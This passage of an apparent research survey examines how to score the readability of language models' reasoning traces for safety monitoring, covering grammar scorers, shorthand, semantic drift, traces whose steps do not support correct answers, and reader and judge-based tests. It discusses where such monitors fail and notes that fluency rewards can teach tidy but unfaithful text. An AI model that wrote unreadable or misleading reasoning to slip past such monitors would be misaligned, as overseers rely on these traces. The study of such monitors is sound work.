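These experiments measured answers and token counts, so they don't show that a person can follow the text. *Chain of Draft*'s examples came from people and are probably readable. But *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) compresses text much further, into a form that Sullivan and Koller describe as illegible to people. Models can still answer questions from it, though they tend to write longer reasoning first when the text is heavily compressed. A model's accuracy is therefore not evidence that a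 clipped trace is a false alarm.

### The Olympiad proofs

Better evidence comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where people had to follow clipped text closely enough to grade it. That July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that three former medallists graded the proofs. The graders worked independently and settled each score only when they all agreed, according to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

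OpenAI's Alexander Wei apologised for the "distinct style" of OpenAI's IMO proofs. A commenter in the discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* noticed that most of the sentences weren't grammatically complete. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) quotes part of a proof that a certain odd prime $r$ can't divide any value of a function. After deriving that $r$ would have to divide $r^n - 1$, the proof continues: "r^n divisible by r, difference -1 mod r, impossible. So cannot."

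A corrector would add several verbs and subjects here, but a reader who knows a little number theory can fill them in. The full argument is that $r$ divides $r^n$, so it can't also divide the number just below it, and the assumption must be false. Epoch AI called the style "oddly telegraphic" but the logic "perfectly human-like", and found no logical gaps in the five solutions.

Other readers had more trouble. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Colin Fraser calls one of OpenAI's proofs "impenetrable" and Google's proof of the same problem hard but possible to read. Ernest Davis, who once came sixth in the US Mathematical Olympiad, compares the style to an informal talk by someone who isn't good at giving talks and keeps muttering reassurances. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* expected the three solutions they read to get full marks, but complained that one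 talked in circles for a long time. The repetition and reassurances aren't grammatical errors, but they may have bothered readers more than the missing verbs did.

The proofs show that experts can follow an argument written largely in fragments, but not that a typical safety reviewer could. OpenAI did its own grading, and the graders may have known the standard solutions, which would have made gaps easier to fill. The proofs were also final answers, which the model may have written more carefully than its private reasoning.

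### Where omission destroys the meaning

Some omissions follow the rules of their register but still remove information that no reader can recover. The headline "Man orders wife to shoot sister", which Haegeman takes from the linguist Tim Stowell, leaves out the word before "sister". That word could be "his" or "her", so the sister could be the man's or his wife's.

*CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models handle compressed language, defines a series of levels that each remove more kinds of word. The telegraphic level removes determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, modal verbs and the word "to". The next keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, and the one after that only nouns and numbers. Here is what they do to an invented sentence:

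| Level | Text |
|---|---|
| Full sentence | If the train is late, Ana may not catch the bus at 5. |
| Telegraphic | train is late, Ana not catch bus 5 |
| Nouns, verbs and numbers | train is Ana catch bus 5 |
| Nouns and numbers | train Ana bus 5 |

The telegraphic version already loses the original reasoning. Without "if" and "may", a possibility reads as a fact, and without "at", five o'clock reads as a bus number. The next level also drops "not", so Ana seems to catch the bus. A corrector could turn the telegraphic version into "The train is late, and Ana does not catch bus 5", which is good English but wrong. A person taking notes would probably have dropped "the" and kept "if".

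Missing articles are therefore a poor sign that reasoning is hard to follow, and missing conditions, negations and referents are a better one. In the baker's solution, "Gives 12 to neighbour, so 60" leaves out who has the 60 rolls, but 72 minus 12 is 60, so the reader can work out that it's the baker. A reader can't use arithmetic to fill such gaps in reasoning about people's motives or a company's policies.

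*Telegraph English* (2026) describes a shorthand designed to avoid these losses. It gives each claim its own line, uses symbols such as "∴" for "therefore", and names things in capitals instead of using pronouns. The paper contrasts it with a program that compresses text by deleting tokens, which can remove a "therefore" or the noun that a pronoun refers to. The paper's evidence concerns models, but a missing noun causes the same problem for people. Grammar tools would probably give *Telegraph English* very low scores, even though its rules protect the words a reader needs.

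### Shorthand as an early warning

Someone monitoring a model for safety might want shorthand flagged anyway, because it could be the first stage of drift. The way Claude Mythos 5's reasoning degraded on the card puzzle offers some support for this. DeepSeek's V3.2 also becomes more clipped as a trace goes on, using fewer forms of "be" and leaving out spaces after commas. Shorthand also makes it harder to work out what a word means when its meaning has changed. Readers could probably guess what "illusions" stands for in "The baker sold twelve illusions of bread for 36 euros", but not in "12 illusions 36".

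Still, clipping has ordinary causes. DeepSeek penalised long reasoning when it trained V3.2, which favoured shorter sentences. Drift can also occur without shorthand. The dog-grooming mistake in Sullivan and Koller's example would be the same with or without articles.

A developer could test the early-warning theory by saving copies of a model throughout training and checking whether more shorthand in one copy predicts more unreadable reasoning in later ones. Even if it does, the developer would have reason to track the rate of omissions over time, but not to treat each clipped passage as unreadable. Most of the flags in the first section's hypothetical set of passages were false alarms of this kind, and a reviewer who kept finding nothing wrong in flagged passages might well stop checking carefully. It makes more sense to report the rate of omissions separately from the alarm for unreadable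 text.

### Making a scorer tolerate shorthand

The easiest remedy is to ignore the kinds of edit that shorthand usually needs. In the baker's solution, ignoring missing articles lowers the count from 13 edits to eight, or 19 per 100 words, which is still worse than a beginner's essay. Ignoring every missing word lowers the count to zero, but the garbled line about tickets still needs replacements and deletions. However, this setting would also fail to penalize text that is unreadable because too many words are missing, such as "train Ana bus 5".

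With a CoLA classifier, which doesn't label errors, one can expand the shorthand first and score the result. A language model can do this, but it should keep every original word in place and insert only words from a short list, such as articles, pronouns and forms of "be", so that it doesn't turn nonsense into sense. A program can check that the model followed these rules. "Bag 3 euros" could then become "A bag is 3 euros", while "Ticket of wanted fifty" would stay garbled.

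The expander has to choose the pronouns, and it can choose the wrong ones. If it turns "so 60" into "so he has 60", it wrongly attributes the baker's rolls to the neighbour, but the sentence will score as well as the correct one. Comparing the pronouns chosen by two different models could reveal some ambiguous passages. Agreement would be weaker evidence that a passage is clear, because models may share habits, as Labib and colleagues found with corrections.

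Retraining takes more work but could teach a scorer the register directly. Flachs and colleagues fine-tuned their better corrector on 4,729 sentences of website text. Its precision doubled from 20% to 40%, but its recall fell from 20% to 15%, so it raised fewer false alarms and missed more errors. A few thousand labelled passages of reasoning might bring a similar improvement.

Those passages should include notes that people wrote for themselves as well as traces, and the labels should record whether a reader could follow the passage. Training on grammar labels would only make the scorer reject shorthand again. Developers could also make examples from clear prose by dropping the words that diarists and note-takers drop. They could make counterexamples by dropping an "if", a "not" or a name that the reader needs. A scorer trained this way might still fail on a new model, since separate training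 runs can produce different habits of language. It would also need the surrounding lines as input, because "Gives 12 to neighbour, so 60" is clear only to someone who has read that there were 72 rolls.

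## Misses: correct sentences without a followable argument

A scorer that didn't penalize shorthand would raise fewer false alarms, but it would still pass a trace of correct sentences that don't form an argument. Better training data won't fix these misses, because a scorer that rates one sentence at a time never compares a step with the steps it relies on.

### Shuffling the steps

A gardener starts filling a 60-litre tank at noon. The tank is already one third full, and her hose delivers 8 litres a minute. When does she finish? Here is an invented solution with invented acceptability scores, first in order and then shuffled:

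| In order | Shuffled |
|---|---|
| The tank holds 60 litres and is one third full, so it contains 20 litres. (0.96) | The hose delivers 8 litres a minute, so this takes 5 minutes. (0.92) |
| That leaves room for 40 litres. (0.94) | The tank holds 60 litres and is one third full, so it contains 20 litres. (0.96) |
| The hose delivers 8 litres a minute, so this takes 5 minutes. (0.92) | She started at noon, so she finishes at 12:05. (0.90) |
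| She started at noon, so she finishes at 12:05. (0.90) | That leaves room for 40 litres. (0.94) |
| **Mean: 0.93** | **Mean: 0.93** |

As with ROSCOE's grammar score, the mean doesn't depend on the order of the steps. Let $f(s)$ be the score of a sentence $s$, calculated from $s$ alone, and let $\sigma$ be any reordering of the $n$ sentences. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(s_{\sigma(i)}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(s_j).$$

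Moving a sentence doesn't change its score, and a reordering uses every sentence exactly once, so both sides add up the same $n$ numbers.

The four steps have 24 possible orders, and only one puts each step after the step it depends on. The mean score is 0.93 in all 24, and the minimum and the share of scores below a cutoff also stay the same. The longest run of low scores can change, but only because reordering moves low-scoring sentences closer together or further apart. If every sentence scores above the cutoff, the longest run is zero in any order.

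A patient reader can put four sentences back in order, but sorting 100, many of them starting with "so" or "this", could take as much work as solving the problem again.

### Six kinds of miss

Wrong order is only one way to lose a reader in good English. These invented lines about the gardener show the others:

| Kind of miss | Example | The reader's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | "After the usual correction, the tank needs 40 litres." | Nothing explains the correction. |
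| Wrong order | The shuffled solution above | Conclusions come before their reasons. |
| Unclear reference | "The tank feeds the barrel while it is filling, so it needs 40 litres more." | "It" could be the tank or the barrel. |
| Shifted meaning | "The hose holds 60 litres and is one third full." | "Hose" now means the tank. |
| Padding | "It is important to consider each quantity carefully before moving on to the next." | Dozens of lines like this bury the useful steps. |
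| Unsupported step | "An hour has 60 minutes and the tank holds 60 litres, so she finishes at 12:05." | The two facts are true but don't give the time. |

Missing premises are hard to define because writers always leave something out. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that deleting a step from a correct solution can make the next step incoherent without making it invalid. If the gardener's solution skips "That leaves room for 40 litres", the next step, "this takes 5 minutes", is still true, but the reader has to work out what "this" is. Most readers could do so here, but a gap of the same size might stop them in a proof about an unfamiliar subject.

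An unsupported step can consist entirely of true statements. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) asked a person to pick out one of two similar pictures from another person's caption. The listener was right 81% of the time when the speaker chose at random among accurate captions of the right picture, and 97% of the time when the speaker could see both pictures and chose the most useful caption. The random captions were accurate English, but some didn't contain what the listener needed to tell the pictures apart.

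Padding is harmless in small amounts. One of Sullivan and Koller's examples asks what John pays to buy each of his three children two pairs of shoes at 60 dollars a pair. A Llama model trained on worked solutions multiplied 2 by 3 and 6 by 60 in two short lines. The version trained by reinforcement learning did the same multiplications in three sentences, using the word "shoes" eight times. Anyone can follow it, but several hundred steps in that style would be exhausting to read.

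### Familiar words with new meanings

Lazaridou and colleagues divide language drift into structural, semantic and pragmatic kinds. A grammar score is suited to detecting structural drift, which affects the form of sentences. Semantic drift can leave the form intact while changing what the words refer to.

The dog-grooming trace is an example. In the problem, John has adopted a dog, and the groomer charges 100 dollars with a 30% discount. Sullivan and Koller's Llama model wrote that the cost of the dog was 100 dollars and that the dog cost 70 dollars after the discount. Its last sentence gave 70 dollars as the cost of the grooming. The arithmetic and the answer are correct, and the sentences are grammatical. A reader who has seen the problem will soon guess that "the dog" stands for the grooming, but anyone else would think that John had bought a dog at a discount.

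Other traces in the paper's appendix have similar problems:

- **Sheep.** Asked how many sheep three cities have together, the Llama model gave the total for all three as 240. That number left out Seattle's 20 sheep, which the model then added to get a second total of 260, the right answer.
- **Friends.** Lily made 50 friends and Amy made 20 more than Lily. A small Gemma model wrote that Lily's total was 100, then added 20 to get the correct combined total of 120. "Lily's total" apparently covered her own 50 friends and 50 of Amy's.
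- **Sausages.** Dylan bought 38 chicken sausages and 6 more fish sausages than that. The Gemma model called 44 the "total", although it is only the number of fish sausages, and then added 38 to get the real total of 82.

These may be mistakes rather than new meanings. After reinforcement learning, the Llama models solved only 23% of the test problems and the Gemma models 12%, so confused solutions are to be expected. Sullivan and Koller describe the examples as anecdotal, and one of the Gemma traces from supervised training is just as confused. In it, the model subtracts 15 from 15 and gets 5, which happens to be the right answer to the problem. To show that a word has acquired a new meaning, researchers would need to find the model using it the same way across many problems.

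Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) reported earlier evidence of this kind in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. They connected two translation programs, one from French to English and one from English to German, and rewarded the first when its English helped the second produce the right German. One of the resulting systems used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the reference translation had "child", although no training text linked the two words. The correct German usually contained "Kind", which the second program had learned to produce from "punk".

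### Rewarding fluency

Lee and colleagues tested whether a reward for fluent English would prevent this. They measured the English with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference. Training on the German reward alone raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 and lowered the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. They then added a reward for English to which a language model assigned high probability, which brought the English score back up to 21.6.

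Most of the improvement was in the small grammatical words. This table gives the percentage of words in the reference translation that the first program also used:

| Reward | "To" | Determiners | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German only | 22% | 57% | 38% | 17% | 32% |
| German and fluency | 55% | 72% | 39% | 18% | 21% |
| German, fluency and pictures | 62% | 74% | 43% | 26% | 33% |

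The fluency reward more than doubled the use of "to" where the reference had it, but nouns and verbs barely improved and adjectives got worse. In one caption, an old man in a black jacket became an old man in a jacket. The third version also rewarded English that matched the picture behind each caption, which restored "black".

A fluency score would have ranked the last two versions in the wrong order. The English from the version without pictures was slightly more probable under a language model, even though it was further from the reference translations. Grammar scores for traces could fail the same way. If a developer added such a score to the training reward, the model might learn to write tidier sentences without keeping their meaning.

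The experiment used small networks to translate captions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reasoning models. A reward for fluency alone did better when the language model had trained on picture captions, reaching an English score of 25.1, compared with 26.2 when pictures were added. A fluency reward seems to protect meaning better when the language model behind it has trained on text about the same subject.

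### Correct answers with invalid traces

A program can check every step of a solution in school mathematics, so it can count the traces whose steps don't support the answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained a 124-million-parameter model on computer-generated problems about quantities such as the number of organs in a manatee. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and every solution was valid. The researchers then tested the model on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level, including levels harder than any in training.

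Their checker compares each step with the problem. It verifies that the step uses the right quantities, that earlier steps have defined them, and that the arithmetic is correct. These are the results for correct answers:

| Operations | Correct answers | With an invalid trace | Invalid traces with no fault of form or arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) | 19 |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) | 200 |
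| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) | 384 |

The traces in the last column look correct until someone compares them with the problem. As problems get harder, their share of invalid traces falls from 95% to 51% because more traces are malformed, but their share of all correct answers rises from 0.5% to 16%.

An English grammar tool might accept even the malformed traces. Most of them failed because the checker couldn't parse them, but the checker applies the rules of a formal notation rather than English grammar. In one case, the model defined a quantity as lowercase "u" and later wrote a capital "U", which a tool trained on essays would be unlikely to flag. All the traces also follow one template, as in "Define Athletic Backpack's Document Box as W; so W = f = 17", so valid and invalid steps would probably get similar scores.

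However, a reader can sometimes follow an invalid trace. In the problem behind that last step, the number of document boxes should equal the number of classrooms at a certain school, which is 0. The model instead used the number of sociology labs at another school, which is 17. A reader who has the problem can follow the step and see the mistake. The final answer was still correct because the model never used the 17 again.

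Errors like this, which didn't change the answer, were common. At 23 operations, 377 of the invalid traces were well formed but had a step with the wrong inputs. In 234 of them, the wrong quantity happened to have the same value as the right one, and in 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. The 31.6% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a reader would be unable to follow the argument. Puduppully and colleagues didn't ask anyone to read the traces, and some of the valid ones may also be hard to follow because they use single letters to name 20 or more quantities.

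The overall pattern doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run. In a second run, 68% of correct answers at 23 operations again had valid traces, and training for twice as long raised this only to 71%. The model is tiny by current standards, but larger models also give correct answers with invalid traces. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a test in which the rate reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

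In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on solutions to the wrong problems. One of these models answered a question about the bones in a shark with three steps about canned peas, canned broth and chicken wings. The steps ended at 0, but the model then gave the correct answer, 11. It solved 82% of problems with up to 15 operations this way, slightly fewer than the 88% solved by a model that wrote no steps. The steps are easy to read and agree with each other, so a scorer could detect the fault only by also reading the question.

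The study also produced unreadable traces that a grammar score should catch. Some models learned from solutions whose opening sentences were a jumble of the right words and symbols. With about a tenth of the sentences jumbled, accuracy at 15 operations was 98.5%, compared with 98.8% for the model trained on clean solutions. Correct answers came with both jumbled traces and grammatical but irrelevant ones, and a grammar score would help detect only the jumbled ones.

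### Readers who lost the thread

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) conducted an online survey of nine experienced users of reasoning models about what makes traces hard to follow. The participants were aged 21 to 31 and were mostly researchers, engineers or students. Each read an example trace containing errors, then tried to understand it, find the wrong steps and explain what caused them. The survey used ratings, lists of possible answers and open questions.

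Three participants complained that the trace was too long or had no summary. Four couldn't connect premises with conclusions when the model corrected itself, branched off or revised earlier text. One of the four also mentioned "abrupt jumps" between steps. Another participant said the model "usually forgets the operational logic used earlier". Chen and colleagues report no findings about grammar.

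Nine people and one example trace are too few to show how common each difficulty is. The survey's lists may also have steered people towards some complaints, and errors like those in the trace would make any text harder to follow. Still, the nine knew reasoning models well, and eight of them said they read traces sometimes or often, so less experienced readers would probably struggle more.

Chen and colleagues then built a tool that displays a trace as a diagram of linked steps, and interviewed 16 other people as they used it on two traces. One was a 97-step arithmetic trace in which the model borrowed a digit incorrectly, arrived at the impossible digit 10, and went back several times to adjust earlier digits. Readers of such a trace have to keep track of which digits still count, and they can't work that out from the grammar of the sentences.

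The other trace was DeepSeek-R1's attempt at a question about baseball statistics from 1977. The model first gave some numbers with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", then used them as established facts in later steps without finding new evidence. It also collected information about one player, Roy White, and then dropped him without comparing him with the others. A sentence score would miss both problems, because the doubtful and confident versions are equally good English and dropping a comparison doesn't make any individual sentence worse.

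### Coherence models and entailment checks

A developer could add a second scorer that compares sentences with each other, such as a document-level coherence model. These models are commonly trained to distinguish texts in their original order from shuffled copies. Such a model should score the gardener's solution higher in its original order than shuffled, so it would add the sensitivity to order that the mean sentence score lacks.

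The coherence model would help less with the other misses. The steps about canned broth are in a sensible order, and padding stays on the subject. A word that has changed its meaning won't look out of place if the reasoning model uses it the same way throughout. The coherence model might also wrongly flag a trace that changes direction for a good reason, as in "Wait, that can't be right", unless its training texts included reasoning of this kind.

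Another option is to have a language model calculate each step's probability given the earlier steps. This makes the score depend on the order of the steps, but padding an argument with repetition could improve the score, because repeated text is easy to predict.

Entailment models, which estimate whether one text supports another, are better suited to detecting unsupported steps. Given the gardener problem, such a model could reject the claim that she finishes at 12:05 because an hour has 60 minutes. Given the groomer problem, it could flag the price of 100 dollars for the dog as unsupported.

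It is hard to choose which steps to compare, because a step may depend on something 50 lines earlier and a 97-step trace has 4,656 pairs of steps. Entailment models trained on general text also seem to be bad at evaluating reasoning. In a comparison that Lee and Hockenmaier describe, one such model was good at checking steps against the supplied evidence, but it scored more than 10 percentage points below prompted language models at judging whether a step followed logically.

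When a model makes a mistake and then fixes it, the correction contradicts the earlier step. Lee and Hockenmaier note that existing measures give such traces low scores, though a reader may find them perfectly clear. Missing steps cause the opposite problem. A conclusion can follow from the earlier steps even if the writer has skipped ten lines of working, and an entailment check that recognised this would pass the step even though the reader couldn't follow it.

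Lee and Hockenmaier compared a range of evaluators and found that those better at detecting contradictions also tended to be better at detecting missing premises. A developer may therefore not need a separate tool for each.

Chen and colleagues built a more elaborate error detector. A language model first identifies the premises of each step. The system then looks up factual claims on the web and translates the reasoning into formulas, which a logic program called Z3 checks. On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, the system found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged contained errors. GPT-5, when asked only whether each sentence was an error, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged contained errors.

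At those rates, if 100 checkable sentences contained 10 errors, the system would find eight of them and also flag about 18 correct sentences. Some false alarms came from the strictness of the logic, because a small leap that any reader would accept makes the check fail. When the system misjudged an early step, it often also flagged the later steps that relied on it, and these later steps accounted for 44% of the false alarms.

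All these checks test for errors, but a trace without errors can still be hard to follow. Since people disagree about which steps a writer may leave out, Lee and Hockenmaier recommend collecting a large set of examples in which people mark which steps a trace can omit.

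## Testing the score against readers and setting an alarm

No published study seems to have tested a grammar score against readers of current reasoning traces, so a developer who wants to use such a score has to run that test first. The hard part is keeping a trace's grammar from influencing the measure of whether readers can follow it.

### Building the test set

The test set should contain the four kinds of reasoning in the train-ticket example: clear prose, followable shorthand, fluent nonsense and garbled text. A random sample won't provide all four, because most models write clear prose nearly all the time. Developers can look for shorthand and garbled text late in long attempts at hard problems, where Claude Mythos 5's reasoning degraded. Fluent nonsense is harder to find because it looks normal. Researchers at Google DeepMind made some for *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought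 Monitorability* by having a Gemini model replace the words of good traces with nonsensical ones while keeping the grammatical structure.

Results on artificial traces should be kept separate from results on natural ones. Golovneva and colleagues found that automatic scores generally agreed better with errors introduced by rule than with experts' judgements of real mistakes. A long trace can contain all four kinds of text, so the developer can treat each page as a separate trace, as long as readers can look back at earlier pages.

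Two groups of people should then label the traces separately. One group decides whether the sentences are well formed, and the other tests whether readers can follow the argument. The second group's instructions shouldn't mention grammar. Otherwise a scorer that penalises missing articles may look accurate only because the readers were told to penalise them too.

### What to ask people

The simplest method is to ask readers for a rating. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports four such studies, each with 25 people recruited through the website Prolific. Each group saw one type of trace for the same five questions and rated, among other things, whether they could follow each step without confusion. DeepSeek-R1's raw traces scored 3.46, and traces that an algorithm generated to be correct scored 4.84. Summaries and explanations of R1's traces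 scored in between. Ratings can evidently detect large differences with few readers, although these participants also saw the model's answer, which may have made some traces seem clearer than they were.

Ratings measure how well people think they understood. A stricter test is to show readers part of a trace and have them predict the next result. Some readers could work that out from the problem alone, so a control group should see only the problem. Suppose 30% of the control group gets the result right, compared with 85% of those who read a clear trace and 35% of those who read a garbled one. In that case, the garbled trace helped hardly anyone.

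The test shouldn't ask readers to guess how the model used its text. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which steps in a trace causally influenced later ones. Participants were right 29% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. Even on questions where agreement was high, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time. The correct answers came from measurements of the model, so someone could follow the written argument well and still answer wrongly. This seriously limits what people can learn from traces, but it is a separate issue from whether they can follow the text.

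### Four error rates instead of one

Here are invented results for a scorer tested on 200 traces of each kind:

| Kind of trace | Flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear prose | 10 of 200 | 5% false alarms |
| Followable shorthand | 110 of 200 | 55% false alarms |
| Fluent nonsense | 30 of 200 | 85% misses |
| Garbled text | 180 of 200 | 10% misses |

The scorer flags 330 traces, and 210 of them (64%) are unfollowable. That percentage is a poor estimate for normal use, because half of the test set is unfollowable by design. The four separate rates are more useful because, if the test traces resemble the ones the model normally writes, the developer can weight each rate by how often that kind of trace occurs in normal use.

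Clear prose should make up more than a quarter of the test set. With 200 traces of clear prose, a 5% false-alarm rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Since most of a model's output is clear prose, three points could mean hundreds of extra false alarms.

### Weak models finishing the task

Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use other models instead. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used two small models with no special training in reasoning, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. They gave each small model a problem and the beginning of a stronger model's trace, and the small model continued the reasoning and gave an answer. They then repeated this, adding three more sentences of the trace each time. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics,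 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test.

Their main score, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all the beginnings of a trace. If a small model sees a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of a trace, and its answers are wrong, right, wrong and right, the trace scores 0.5. A second measure, the regression rate, is the share of additions that turned a right answer into a wrong one. In this example it is one in three. The regression rate could help locate confusing passages.

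The ranking for transfer utility doesn't simply follow accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked tenth for transfer utility in the paper's table and eleventh in its text. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and ranked first for transfer utility, so Roytburg and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest.

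Some evidence suggests that the score measures something useful to a monitor. Roytburg and colleagues had weak models judge whether traces were correct, including traces in which a larger model had planted an error. In mathematics, when Phi-3-Mini called a trace wrong, it was more often correct if the trace came from a model with high transfer utility. The rank correlation was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. Controlling for trace length reduced these correlations to 0.84 and 0.48. On the science questions, the same control reduced the correlation for planted errors from 0.77 to −0.09. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the weak models didn't know enough science to check those traces, however well written the traces were.

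Trace length is a problem for the score. Traces from Nvidia's OpenReasoning model averaged 5,716 tokens, while those from Gemma-3-12B averaged 686. The first tenth of an OpenReasoning trace is therefore almost as long as a whole Gemma trace, and may well contain more help. Transfer utility correlated with length at 0.68, but the ranking adjusted for length was still similar to the original (a correlation of 0.73).

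The method also scores only traces that led to correct answers, on problems that all 12 models solved, so the data probably include few garbled traces from hard problems, which are the ones of most interest here. Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers, and they acknowledge that what suits a small model may not suit a person. For example, a small model might fail on shorthand that a mathematician reads easily.

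### Guessing the answer without the question

Sullivan and Koller adapted this design to measure drift. They cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and asked three small models to guess the answer it was leading to. These readers didn't see the question, so they couldn't solve the problem without using the trace. A guess counted as right if it matched the writing model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

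This is a sensible way to measure followability, because a reader can follow a bad argument to its bad conclusion. Sullivan and Koller trained one copy of each starting model with reinforcement learning and gave another supervised training on worked solutions. At each cut, they subtracted the readers' success on the supervised model's traces from their success on the reinforcement-learning model's traces, then took the area under the resulting curve. A negative area means the reinforcement-learning traces were harder to guess from.

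| Starting model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised training | Area, best versions | Area, versions with similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

For Llama and Gemma, the gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy, so the reinforcement-learning models' weaker math doesn't explain it. Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, and its traces did not become harder to guess from.

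Because the test hides the question, it favours traces that restate the problem. A trace that begins "So she has 12 left" can score badly even if it would be clear to anyone who can see the problem, as a person monitoring a model usually can. The test also penalises traces that reach the decisive calculation late. After reinforcement learning, 77% of the Llama models' answers were wrong, and a reader that corrected a mistake would count as having failed to follow the trace. The readers had at most about a billion parameters, and all the problems were school arithmetic.

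The choice of reader can also change the result. When Sullivan and Koller used other training runs of the same model as readers, the area for Qwen rose from 0.02 to 0.56. Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning could apparently read one another's traces more easily than outside readers could. A developer who tests a model's traces on other runs of that model could therefore get a result that is too favorable, at least for some models.

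### Asking a judge with a rubric

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* uses a single large model as the judge. The judge scores each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning behind the answer. A legibility score of 0 means total gibberish, 2 means some parts make no sense, and 4 means the whole trace is understandable.

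The Google DeepMind team tested the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on traces they damaged deliberately. They encoded some in ciphers, translated some into a fictional language, switched languages every few words in others, and imitated the odd style of problematic traces from earlier research. Legibility fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%, depending on the damage. When they deleted reasoning steps instead, coverage fell but legibility often stayed high.

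These tests show that the judge detects severe damage, but not how well it handles the milder, stranger text that models write on their own. The team warns that the judge may overestimate how readable traces are in practice. On undamaged traces from five models, average legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With averages this high and close together, the ratings are of little use for ranking models or testing a grammar score.

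The bigger weakness for this purpose is the prompt's statement that legibility "starts at the pure language level (e.g., grammar, vocabulary, and syntax)". A grammar score could therefore agree with the judge partly because the judge is grading grammar. The prompt's examples are less strict about grammar. A line of bare equations that finds the hypotenuse of a triangle gets full marks for legibility, while a grammatical story about clouds shaped like "9+16" gets 2 out of 4. Still, anyone using this judge to validate a grammar score should remove that statement and check whether the ratings change. They should also remove the rule that gives 0 to a trace in a different language from the question, unless they want to measure language mixing.

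Other recent prompts avoid the word "grammar" but mix readability with other qualities. *Ring-Zero* (2026) has a judge compare two traces for smooth progression, explicit reasons and freedom from hallucinations, so a clearly explained mistake would lose marks. *CLORE* (2026) asks three judges from different companies what percentage of a trace is illegible or irrelevant, then averages their estimates. Averaging should reduce the effect of one judge's quirks, but the question counts readable digressions the same as corrupted text.

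| Yardstick | Reader | Sees the problem? | What counts as success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues | Two small models | Yes | A correct answer from part of the trace | Favours long traces; correct traces only |
| Sullivan and Koller | Three small models | No | Matching the writing model's answer | Penalises traces that rely on the problem |
| *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* | One large model | Yes | A high rating on a rubric | Grades grammar too; scores near the maximum |

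These measures can give conflicting results. GPT-OSS-120B came near the bottom for transfer utility but scored 99.7% for legibility with the Gemini judge. Its traces may be easy to read but too brief to help a small model. A developer could run the rubric and one of the answer-guessing tests on every trace, then have people read a sample of the traces on which the results conflict.

### When the server garbles the text

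Even a good score can lead to the wrong conclusion if the text being scored doesn't represent the model. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which Sullivan and Koller cite, reported a lot of illegible reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the researcher nostalgebraist doubted this because the R1 traces they had seen were usually fluent, and reran the R1 test.

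The test used 100 questions from GPQA without the multiple-choice options. R1 answered each one three times, and GPT-4o rated the reasoning, with higher scores for less legible text. R1's weights are public, so many companies run the model and sell access to it. Jose's original requests went to one of these providers, Targon. nostalgebraist kept Jose's code and settings but sent the requests to another, Novita.

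| | Targon (original) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Fully correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Both providers seem to have used the same compressed number format for the model's weights, so the format doesn't explain the difference. The accuracy figures suggest Targon's version was the faulty one. On questions where the original reasoning was highly illegible on average, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. One of the original traces contained "base abstracts tot tern a and one", which nostalgebraist compares to picking words at random from the model's vocabulary.

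In a reply, the original paper's author called the argument "pretty convincing" and regretted not testing each provider's accuracy first. They still thought illegible reasoning might help a model, even if legible reasoning would help it more.

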